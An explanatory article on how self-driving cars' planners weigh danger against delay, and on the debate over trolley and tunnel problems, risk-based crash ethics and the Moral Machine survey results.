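# Self-driving cars and the trolley problem: why a machine that decides is hard to make both useful and safe

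## How a self-driving car decides, and what the trolley problem asks

In a self-driving car, hardware and software do the driving, with no human at the wheel. Engineers call them the automated driving system. The system has to get people where they are going and almost never kill anyone. A car that stays parked hits nobody, but it is useless. A car moving at any speed carries some risk, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A child can run out from between two vans, and the faster the car is going, the more distance it needs to stop. So the people who build the system have to decide in advance how much risk a quicker trip is worth, for streets they have never seen.

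The best-known illustration of this conflict is the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy about who should die in the path of a runaway tram. It covers one rare case, a crash that nobody can prevent any longer. Most of the rest of the conflict occurs continuously in ordinary traffic, when nobody is about to die.

### What counts as driverless

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Driverless operation means Level 4, at which the automated driving system does all the driving within stated limits and nobody in the car has to watch the road or take over. These limits, called the operating domain, are the roads, speeds and weather for which the makers designed the system. When the car cannot or should not continue, it performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. Many services also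 have remote assistants who answer queries from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a path, but do not steer.

Late in 2026 Alphabet's Waymo is the largest driverless service in the United States. It was open to the public in 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed within two weeks, but Waymo still had no permit for London (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that month, about 51,000 a day, and the same data showed that nearly half the miles carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, against more than 200 million for Waymo, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis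 Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether Tesla's figure includes miles under human supervision. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, runs in Austin and Dallas. The big operators in China are Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, and Pony AI. Baidu (2026) reported over 240 million fully driverless kilometres in August, when its cars in Dubai joined the Uber app. Pony AI's quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange announcement, list a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb. The mileage and fleet figures are the companies' own.

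### One decision, step by step

A self-driving car is going 25 miles an hour on a two-lane city street. A delivery van has stopped ahead in the same lane with its hazard lights on.

The car first has to sense the van, using cameras, radar and, in many systems, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains that these sensors give an incomplete picture because their range and fidelity are limited, objects hide other objects, and the street changes while the computer processes a reading. Unlike a chess program, which has the position of every piece, the car detects only the back of the van and has to allow for anyone who might be standing in front of it. Roff expects such cars to rely on a model called a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the system assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, takes an action,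 observes the result, updates the probabilities and acts again.

Next, the software classifies each object it has sensed as a van, a cyclist, a pedestrian or a plastic bag in the wind. It can raise a false alarm, making the car react to a hazard that is not there, or it can miss a real hazard. If engineers require more evidence before the car treats something as a hazard, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more hazards. This tradeoff mattered in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

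The software then predicts what might happen next and gives each possibility a probability. The van will probably stay put, but it might pull out, its door might open, or the driver might walk round the front with a parcel.

Only now does the planner come in, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It generates a large number of trajectories, each of them one candidate path with a speed at every point. Some stop behind the van, some creep past it, some swing wide. In the design that *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) describes, the planner samples a varied set of trajectories, scores every one with a cost function, and executes the cheapest. *MP3* (2021) puts the same step in a line of mathematics, which in shortened form is

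τ* = argmin f(τ; w)

Here τ is a trajectory, f is the cost function and w denotes its weights. The car chooses τ*, the trajectory with the lowest score among all those it can physically follow.

The car repeats this whole sequence several times a second with new sensor readings, so it drives only the first stretch of any trajectory before another replaces it. This lets it correct itself quickly, but it can also make the car switch back and forth between plans, such as going round an obstacle and waiting behind it. One planner in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) therefore includes a "consistency cost", a penalty for changing trajectory from one planning cycle to the next.

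### The cost function

Published cost functions differ in detail, but most of them fit a general form:

J = w1·danger + w2·delay + w3·discomfort + w4·rule-breaking

J is the total score of one trajectory, and each w is a weight, a number that fixes how much its term counts.

The danger terms in *LookOut* (2021) penalise a trajectory if the car's outline would overlap the predicted outline of another road user, if the car would pass close to others at speed, or if it would follow the vehicle ahead too closely to stop comfortably if that vehicle braked hard. Other terms reward distance travelled along the route, which in effect penalises delay. The planner also penalises hard acceleration and braking, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and straying from the lane.

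Because the car works with probabilities, the danger term has to as well. *QuAD* (2024) scales the penalties that involve other road users by the probability that somebody occupies the space. A trajectory through a spot with a 2 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian therefore gets a small penalty, whereas with a yes-or-no detector it would get either none or the full penalty for a collision.

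Suppose the car has two trajectories left to choose between. In one it stops and waits; in the other it slows to 15 miles an hour, crosses the solid centre line and goes round the van. The numbers here are invented, and higher is worse.

| Term | Weight | Wait behind the van | Go round the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Delay | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Discomfort | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rule-breaking | 2 | 0 | 2 |
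| **Total J** | | **15** | **21** |

Waiting scores 5 + 8 + 2 + 0 = 15 and going round scores 15 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 21. The car chooses the lower score, so it waits. If the weight on delay doubles from 1 to 2 and the other weights stay the same, waiting scores 5 + 16 + 2 + 0 = 23 and going round scores 15 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 22. The car then pulls out across the line, even though the street and the chance that the van's driver steps out with a parcel haven't changed.

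Only the ratios between the weights matter, since multiplying all four by ten doesn't change how the car ranks trajectories. With danger at 5 and delay at 1, the car will accept up to five units of delay to avoid one unit of danger. With delay at 2, it will accept only two and a half. Somebody has to choose this ratio, which determines how much time the car will give up for safety. Raising the danger weight indefinitely doesn't avoid the choice, because past some point the car will rank staying at the kerb above every other trajectory.

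Real weights look about as arbitrary as the invented ones. One of the cost functions in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort* has four terms with weights of 50, 10, 30 and 20. In another planner, which ran on a converted golf cart, a higher weight on keeping to the centre of the lane produced trajectories nearer the centre, but had the unintended effect of worsening their scores on clearance from obstacles. Choosing weights is hard partly because some of what engineers want has no natural unit. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) lists first among the difficulties of planning that comfort and perceived safety are hard to express in numbers.

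In systems trained end to end, where one neural network learns to turn sensor data into a trajectory, there may be no list of weights for the trade-offs that an engineer can edit. The trade-offs are implicit in the data and the training. *Learning Interpretable End-to-End Vision-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a system between the two approaches. Its planner has an explicit cost function, but training sets the weights by comparing the planner's trajectories with those of human drivers. If the drivers in the data tended to squeeze past parked vans, the planner will tend to do the same, even though no engineer set a weight for delay.

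Pony AI describes a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which software that has learned basic driving practises in simulation and improves according to its results. The company aims to get beyond the limits of human driving data. But the software can improve only if its results are scored, and people decide how to score them. Roff makes the same point about learning systems in general, that the engineer's job is to define the objective and that the moral choices are made in defining it.

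### Foot's driver, Thomson's bystander

The English philosopher Philippa Foot published the original trolley case in 1967, in an essay on abortion and the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, that doctrine permits an act whose harm is a foreseen side effect and forbids one that intends harm, even for a good end. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and anyone on the track he enters will die. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge can save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

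In both cases, one person's death would save five. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but hardly anyone thinks the judge should sacrifice one person.

Foot thought the difference lay in killing and letting die. In her view, our duty not to harm people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few as possible. The judge, however, can avoid killing anyone. If he refuses to execute an innocent man, the rioters do the killing, and he has only failed to save their victims.

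The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976. In articles from that year and 1985, she tested this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander who stands next to a switch beside the track. If the bystander does nothing, five people die, but she has not killed them. If she throws the switch, she kills one person. On Foot's account, the stricter duty not to kill should stop her, yet most people think she may throw the switch. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 68 per cent would switch, 8 per cent would not, and the rest were undecided or held some other view.

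In the footbridge case, a bystander on a bridge above the track can stop the tram only by pushing a large man into its path. She faces the same choice as in the switch case, to kill one person or let five die, but most people say she must not push him. Since people judge Thomson's two cases differently, the distinction between killing and letting die cannot fully explain their judgments.

One possible difference between the two cases is that the death of the man on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, while the death of the man on the bridge is a means of saving them. One test is to imagine that the victim escapes. If the man on the side track jumps clear, the five still live, so saving them didn't require his death. If the man on the bridge dodges the push, the five die, because the plan depended on his body stopping the trolley. Philosophers still dispute whether this difference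 justifies judging the two cases differently, and Shelly Kagan is among those who reject the argument.

A self-driving car is closer to Foot's driver than to either bystander, because its system is already driving. The equivalent of the forked track is an unavoidable collision, where the car will hit something on every trajectory it can still take. The situation is a dilemma if those trajectories would harm different people.

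Roff thinks comparing self-driving cars to the trolley problem does more harm than good. The person in a trolley case makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow, while a car's planner makes a long series of choices based on probabilities. By the time a collision is unavoidable, many of the planner's earlier choices have helped bring the car there. Training could not teach the system how to resolve a dilemma either, because someone would first have to tell it which outcome was right, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

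This account of how the software works is hard to fault, but it does less to settle the moral question, because a cost function ranks harms whether or not its designers considered trolley cases. *LookOut*, for instance, computes its collision cost separately for each class of road user, so it could weight hitting a pedestrian differently from hitting a truck. Patrick Lin, a philosopher whom Roff quotes and disagrees with, defends trolley cases as a way to isolate assumptions of that sort, such as whether the number of people harmed matters. He adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right, and so bear more of the responsibility when it is wrong.

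## The tunnel problem as a programming question

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, set out the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). Unlike Foot's tram driver, the person in the vehicle is also at risk. You are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, near the entrance to a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. A later wording, in Queen's University's *The ethics of driverless cars*, adds that the car cannot brake in time.

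Millar mainly asks who should decide who dies. He thinks the case has no correct answer that a designer could apply to everybody. Readers were divided when Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) polled them, with 64 per cent of the 113 respondents saying the car should go straight on. Millar argues that this is an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and in medicine such decisions belong to the patient. Patients choose whether to have chemotherapy and whether they want CPR if their heart stops, and a doctor who overrides them acts paternalistically. A manufacturer that fixes the answer for all its customers is paternalistic in the same way. Millar would let an elderly passenger choose the wall every time and let somebody else choose never to swerve. He accepts that a car can't ask about everything, so he would require the passenger's input only for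 the gravest choices, much as hospitals ask for explicit consent only when the matter warrants it.

The analogy with a patient who refuses chemotherapy is flawed because she risks her own life, while a passenger who sets the car to go straight on risks the child's. A reader who commented on the Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* offered a better comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

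The post is a reply to Millar by the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp. He suspects there is a right answer and we just don't know it. Some people will say that a driver who runs the child over kills unjustly, and others that she has a right not to sacrifice herself. Hardly anyone will say she does wrong by hitting the wall. So a driver who wants to minimise her chance of doing wrong should hit the wall, and Crisp thinks the car should be programmed to do the same, other things equal. He makes an exception for people who step out on purpose to make a car swerve. If the car could not tell them from innocent people, he says, perhaps it should always carry on.

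The inference from driver to program is weak, though. People admire the driver because she chooses to give up her own life. A passenger whose car steers her into a wall on its manufacturer's instructions makes no such choice. Somebody else made it for her, possibly years earlier.

### From the tunnel to the road

A programmer who took the tunnel problem as a specification would get stuck at once, because it stipulates that one option certainly kills the child and the other certainly kills you, and no car can know that. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, points out that most crashes kill nobody, and that small changes in speed or angle can greatly change a pedestrian's injuries. She cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 and more than five times the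 risk at 30. The risk also depends on the person. According to Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk passenger twice as likely as a sober one.

The car also has more than two options. Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, suggests that it could brake and swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, in case the child moves just enough to survive. A planner would evaluate dozens of such compromises. The tunnel problem rules them all out so that the reader has to choose between hitting the child and hitting the wall.

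Lin holds a car's designers to a stricter standard than a driver in an emergency, because the designers decide what the car will do long before the crash. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, two philosophers who attacked the trolley comparison in 2016, do the same. Lin also raises a legal worry about deciding in advance in the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically*. In his example, a couch falls off a truck on a Los Angeles freeway, and the self-driving car has a big rig close behind it, an SUV on its left and a smaller sedan on its right. If programmers have told the car to hit the SUV because it could probably take the impact, the collision is premeditated, and in 2016 Lin thought no court had tested whether that was legal.

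The designers' decision is also a policy, which every car with the same software will carry out. Barbara Fried, a critic of trolley cases whom Roff quotes, complains that the cases hardly ever address what would happen if people applied the same principle on a large scale. Frances Kamm, one of the main writers on the trolley problem, provided an early exception in 1996 that is much closer to a car maker's decision than the tunnel problem is. Nyholm (2023) recalls in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that she imagined a self-driving ambulance that somebody must program in advance either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if it hits pedestrians on the way, or never to do so.

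The tunnel problem also has only one decision-maker, "the car", whereas a real case has a company, its regulators and its customers. Goodall borrows a scheme from the risk ethicist Sven Ove Hansson, who asks of any risk who runs it, who benefits from it and who decides on it. The passenger and the child both run a risk, but the passenger gets a ride in return and the child gets nothing. The company decides and makes money from the ride without facing the physical risk itself.

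Finally, the car can only estimate the probability that it is facing a child. Goodall describes a car that must decide whether to change lanes when it estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. Davnall adds that sensors near the ground can't count people standing behind other people, and that staggering may come from drink or illness. A car that looked up such facts in databases would have to collect them constantly about everyone nearby, because it would have no time to do so once a crash was imminent.

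### The tunnel problem with probabilities

Suppose the car brakes hard whichever way it steers, and that the risks are as follows, using invented numbers. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.12 probability of killing the child. If it swerves, it has a 0.05 probability of killing the passenger and a 0.02 probability of killing the child, because it may still clip the child. Adding the probabilities for each option gives 0.12 expected deaths for staying in its lane and 0.07 for swerving, so a car that minimises expected deaths swerves.

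Now let q be the probability that the object really is a child. If it isn't, it is a cardboard box, and hitting it kills nobody. The wall is just as hard in either case. Expected deaths are then

brake in lane: 0.12q

swerve: 0.05 + 0.02q

The two are equal when 0.10q = 0.05, that is, at q = 0.5.

| Probability q that it is a child | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.120 | 0.070 |
| 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
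| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.054 |

At q = 0.4 the car should stay in its lane and brake, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that a child is lying there. Leaving the lane would expose the passenger to a 1-in-20 risk of death, and in 60 per cent of cases it would do so only to avoid a box.

The car updates q with every sensor reading, but it keeps moving between readings. At 40 miles an hour it covers nearly 18 metres a second, so waiting half a second for a more reliable estimate uses up about 9 metres of road. Braking early does little harm if the object turns out to be a box, so a sensible planner brakes at a low q and delays swerving until it has more readings. By then there may be no room to swerve, which supports Roff's point that the car never faces a single choice with all the facts available.

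The threshold of 0.5 also depends on counting the two deaths equally. Suppose the passenger's death counts λ times as much as the child's, where λ is a weight that no sensor can measure. The expected harm of swerving is then 0.05λ + 0.02q, and the threshold moves to q = 0.5λ. At λ = 1.5, the car swerves only if the estimated probability of a child is at least 75 per cent. Above λ = 2, it never swerves, even if that probability is 100 per cent.

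Davnall would object to the figure of 0.05 for the passenger's risk. Tyres have limited grip, and steering and braking both use it. A swerving car must therefore either brake less, and hit whatever it hits at a higher speed, or exceed the limit and skid. A skidding car may spin and strike the wall side-on, which is more dangerous. Davnall quotes figures for drivers: at an impact speed of 30 miles an hour, 3 per cent die in a frontal collision and 25 per cent when something strikes the side of the car. If the chance of a spin raised the passenger's risk from 0.05 to 0.10, swerving would result in 0.12 expected deaths even with a child certainly in the road, the same as braking in lane. If the risk were any higher, braking would be better at every value of q.

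Davnall concludes from this that a car facing an unavoidable collision should always brake in a straight line, provided no other vehicle is involved. Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, had said much the same in 2016, that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes". Tyre physics alone can't establish "always", because with some numbers, like those above, swerving turns out better. The argument therefore depends on her second claim, that a car can hardly ever determine that it is in such a case, because this would require knowing the grip of the road, the hardness of whatever stands beside it and what the people nearby will do. This seems right for the tunnel. Davnall admits that the question gets harder when a truck comes head-on, since the car's own speed is then no longer the only danger.

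### Whether trolley cases matter for cars

In an article for general readers, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich writes that "extreme situations are a distraction" and that the hard questions come up in ordinary ones. One such question is how hard a car should brake at a crosswalk when a pedestrian might step out but probably won't. Keeling (2019) gives the fullest defence of trolley cases against him and the other critics in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, addressing their objections one at a time.

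Himmelreich doubts that a car could ever be in a trolley case. A car going slowly can stop, and one going too fast to stop probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit. Keeling offers a counterexample in which a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. But his argument doesn't depend on this example. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles have no size and bounce off each other perfectly. No real gas is like that, but engineers can still learn a lot about real gases from the law. Keeling argues that a trolley case similarly leaves out distracting details to show which features of an act make it right or wrong.

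Some researchers hold that a car's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and Keeling tests this with a good example. Imagine a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill people. If the car speeds up and rams the motorcyclist, it will kill him and save the crowd. A car programmed only to minimise total harm would have to ram him. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, and presumably most people would agree. If so, it must matter whether the car does the harm or only fails to prevent it, and the rule of minimising expected deaths, which looked reasonable in the tunnel, is wrong as it stands. We can learn this from the example even if we don't expect such a crash to happen.

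Nyholm and Smids make a different objection, that reasoning about risk is a different kind of thing from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car gives each possible world ω a credence, or probability, cr(ω). Each action a leads to some outcome x in each world, and each outcome has a moral value u(x). The car should take the action with the largest sum

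Σ cr(ω) · u(x)

In the tunnel problem, q is part of the credences and λ is part of the values. Keeling says that trolley cases bear only on u. They help settle what counts as a better or worse outcome, and until someone settles that, there is nothing to multiply the probabilities by.

This works only if the value of an outcome stays the same whether it is certain or merely possible, and there is reason to doubt that. Davnall repeats Fried's example of a city that builds a sports stadium. Any large building project carries a small risk of killing a worker, and cities accept that risk for the sake of sport. But trading one worker's life for some seasons of football sounds monstrous when both outcomes are certain. Similarly, Goodall notes that people will spend far more to save trapped miners than they usually spend to prevent a death. He suggests that the weight of a life should rise faster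 than the probability of losing it. One simple way to do that is to square each person's risk before adding. Braking in lane then scores 0.0144q² and swerving 0.0025 + 0.0004q², so the car should swerve once q passes about 0.42 instead of 0.5. Everyone's life still counts equally, but the threshold is lower because the rule penalizes putting a large risk on one person. People's answers to a case with two certain deaths can't show whether they want such a rule.

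Keeling is right about which features matter, such as the difference between killing and letting die, but he has not shown that we can use trolley cases to work out how much weight each should get. An engineer setting the weights of a cost function needs to know both.

Some philosophers have written algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted action. Derek Leben's, for instance, compares the chances of survival and picks the action that is best for whoever is worst off. In the tunnel, the worst-off person has a 0.88 chance of surviving if the car brakes in lane and a 0.95 chance if it swerves, so the car swerves. Keeling accepts that cars cannot drive by such rules, because the survival chances are not available to them and much of their software learns from data and contains no explicit rules to replace. He relies instead on a distinction from utilitarian ethics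 between what makes an act right and the method an agent should use to decide. On his view, trolley cases help to work out what makes an act right, and designers then have to find software whose behaviour comes close to that standard. This answers Himmelreich's objection about engineering but only partly answers Roff, who doubts that philosophers will ever agree on what makes the act right.

Himmelreich's last objection is that because people disagree about morality, society needs a political compromise, not one person's verdict on a trolley case. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept how the cars behave, but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority could approve an immoral rule. Both can be right. A company would overstep if it programmed its cars by a philosopher's argument alone or followed a poll on whom to run over.

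By 2023 Nyholm had softened his view. He now finds the comparison useful directly, where trolley cases raise the same questions as cars, or indirectly, because listing the differences shows what matters in real crashes. This is true, but it is a rather weak point because it applies to almost any comparison.

### The engineers' answer

Many engineers think the philosophers are discussing something that will not happen. In *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, a 2026 French article from Caradisiac, David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, says that journalists and philosophers talk about the trolley problem but engineers don't. He says engineers design the car never to get into such a situation and, above all, never to react too late, as a human might. According to the article, Volvo Autonomous Solutions takes the same view.

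A car that approached the tunnel slowly enough to stop would have no dilemma. But it would have to slow down on every trip for every tunnel, bend and parked van where a child might be, and there is almost never a child there. Choosing its speed again means deciding how much delay to accept for how much safety. Even good driving can't prevent a tree from coming down or a couch from falling off a truck. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* calculates that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide and a trolley case comes up only once in 12 billion miles, there are still about 1,000 cases a year. The rate is a guess, but at that rate a fleet with Waymo's 200 million miles would have had about a 1-in-60 chance of meeting even one. A company's never having seen a trolley case is therefore little evidence of how common they will be when such cars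 are everywhere.

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on the problem with Ford, gives the best reply to Twohig in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He says that a car with no rule for a dilemma will still do something when it faces one, though it may be fair for companies to say that they don't program trolley problems. At the tunnel, the car's planner will, as usual, pick the trajectory with the lowest total penalty. Hitting the child and hitting the wall each carry a penalty, and leaving the lane may carry a small one. If the first two are nearly equal, the lane penalty, which an engineer may have set to stop the car from weaving, will determine who is at risk.

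Gerdes proposes his own rule, drawn from American traffic law. Drivers owe a duty of care to everyone on the road, and they may break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. If a cyclist swings into the car's path, the car must do everything it physically can to miss him, including crossing an empty oncoming lane. But it may not swerve into another driver who was obeying the law, so the danger stays with the person who caused it. The car doesn't compare how many people would die or how badly each would be hurt, which Gerdes thinks it could not work out anyway.

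For Lin's freeway this gives a clear answer, since neither the sport-utility vehicle nor the sedan has done anything wrong. Its answer for the tunnel is less comfortable. If the passenger counts as an uninvolved person, the car would brake as hard as it could and stay off the wall, and the child would bear the remaining risk because she ran into the road. Adults can perhaps agree to live by that bargain, but a small child has not agreed to it, and her parents would have to keep her away from the traffic.

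### Pricing everyday risks

Goodall wants to replace the trolley problem with risk management, the method that safety officials use for dams and reactors. He takes his main example from a Google patent by Eric Teller and Peter Lombrozo, filed on 11 June 2014, the day Robohub published the tunnel problem. In the example, a self-driving car is waiting at a junction behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and nobody is about to die. The truck may be waiting at a red light or broken down at a green one. Moving into the left lane would let the car see the light, but it carries other risks. The patent lists these risks and gives each a penalty, calculated by multiplying the size of the bad event by its probability.

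| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses what its camera sees from here | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses what another sensor detects from here | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
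| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

If the car is not planning to turn right, the penalties add up to 8, and it should move only if the better view is worth more than that. If it is planning to turn, they add up to 58. Hitting a pedestrian has 2,000 times the magnitude of a missed turn, yet the missed turn outweighs all four crash risks together, which come to 6.5, because it is certain and the crashes are very unlikely. The magnitudes are only examples, and Goodall warns that a working car might use quite different ones. But the table still expresses the harm of hitting a pedestrian in the same units as a missed turn, for a manoeuvre that drivers make every day without thinking.

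Governments publish such prices too. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those values, preventing one death is worth about 707,000 hours of travel time, or roughly 80 years. An engineer looking for a defensible ratio between danger and delay could start there.

The method appeals to Goodall because anyone can check the calculation afterwards. Investigators can see why the car moved, and the company can correct a probability or a magnitude that was wrong. The method also handles cases where strict rules give bad results. A car programmed to avoid pedestrians first, other vehicles second and objects third, whatever the odds, might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of missing another car when it could have braked and had a minor collision.

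But a calculation that adds up everyone's risk doesn't account for who bears it. Goodall describes another patent, by Dolgov and Urmson, in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The middle car moves slightly to the right, away from the truck, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less harm overall. The shift hardly matters on any one trip. Over millions of miles, though, truck drivers will have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. If small cars mostly belong to poorer people, the software has moved risk from truck drivers to poorer people without either group's consent.

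## The Moral Machine and what people want the car to do

Goodall's risk tables need a magnitude for every bad event. Psychologists have tried to get such values from the public by asking people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot save everyone. One reason for asking is that people who hate the rules a car follows may refuse to ride in it or share a road with it.

### A car for other people to buy

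Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), paying each participant 25 cents. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, of 451 people, the number of pedestrians varied from one to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

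The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some cases with a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral. But when they rated how likely they were to buy a car that would make that sacrifice, the median was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

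The last two surveys, of 376 and 393 people, were about the law. Average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. To see why, suppose everyone rides and walks equally often, and every dilemma sets one passenger against ten pedestrians. A person is then ten times as likely to be one of the pedestrians as the passenger. If her risk of being the passenger in a dilemma is one unit, her total risk of death depends on her own car and everyone else's as follows.

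| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 11 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 10 |

A buyer lowers her own risk by one unit if she chooses the protective car, whatever other buyers choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 10, when it could have been 1.

The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, as with compulsory vaccination. Bonnefon and colleagues fear that such a law would backfire here, because people who refuse to buy the regulated cars would keep driving themselves and might kill more people than the law saves. Since dilemmas are so rare, even a short delay in adoption could outweigh the law's benefits. The evidence for such a delay is thin, though, because it consists of what people said in 2015 about a product none of them could buy, and the researchers warned that opinions might change. Most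 passengers in driverless cars today hail a ride from a company and never choose the car's software. They could switch to a rival that promised to protect them, but only if companies advertised how their cars handle dilemmas.

### How the Moral Machine built its cases

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then joined a larger team that put such cases to the public on a website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The site opened in June 2016, and by December 2017 it had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In every case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and one of two groups will die. Users click on the outcome they prefer, usually in sessions of 13 cases.

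The team varied nine attributes. Six distinguish the two groups: humans or pets, more or fewer members, younger or older, female or male, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. Each session contains two cases on each of these six, plus one entirely random case.

To build a case about age, the software picks a number from one to five and draws that many pairs of characters, each pair of the same sex but different ages. It might pair a girl with a woman, and a man with an old man. The girl and the man then form one group and the woman and the old man form the other, so the groups differ only in age. In cases about numbers, both sides start with the same characters, and one side gets extra ones.

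The software then sets the other three attributes at random: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing on green, on red or without a signal. This gives 18 versions (2 × 3 × 3) of each of 1,421,927 line-ups of characters, or about 26 million cases.

Because the attributes vary at random, the team can measure the effect of one of them by a subtraction. For age, it is

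effect = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

averaged over everything else in the cases. The result was 0.49. Exactly one group survives each time, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and a difference of 0.49 means that users spared the younger group in about 74.5 per cent of cases and the older group in 25.5 per cent. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

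### What the users chose

Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were stronger than the preference for sparing the young. Next came sparing people who crossed legally, then people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. When the team compared single characters with an ordinary adult, a girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher. Only a baby in a pushchair had a higher chance than a girl, and criminals had a lower chance than dogs.

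These effect sizes partly reflect how the team paired the groups, with young people always set against older people and humans always set against pets. In a case with two young groups, the user's view about age could not affect the choice. If such cases had been as common as the others, Awad and colleagues expect that the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species would have halved, while those of legal crossing and staying on course would have grown. An engineer who used 0.49 in a cost function would therefore be building in the website's pairing choices as well as its users' preferences.

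Preferences also differed between countries. The team sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their results were across the nine effects. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America together with France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people, and had a weaker preference than those in the other clusters for sparing humans over pets.

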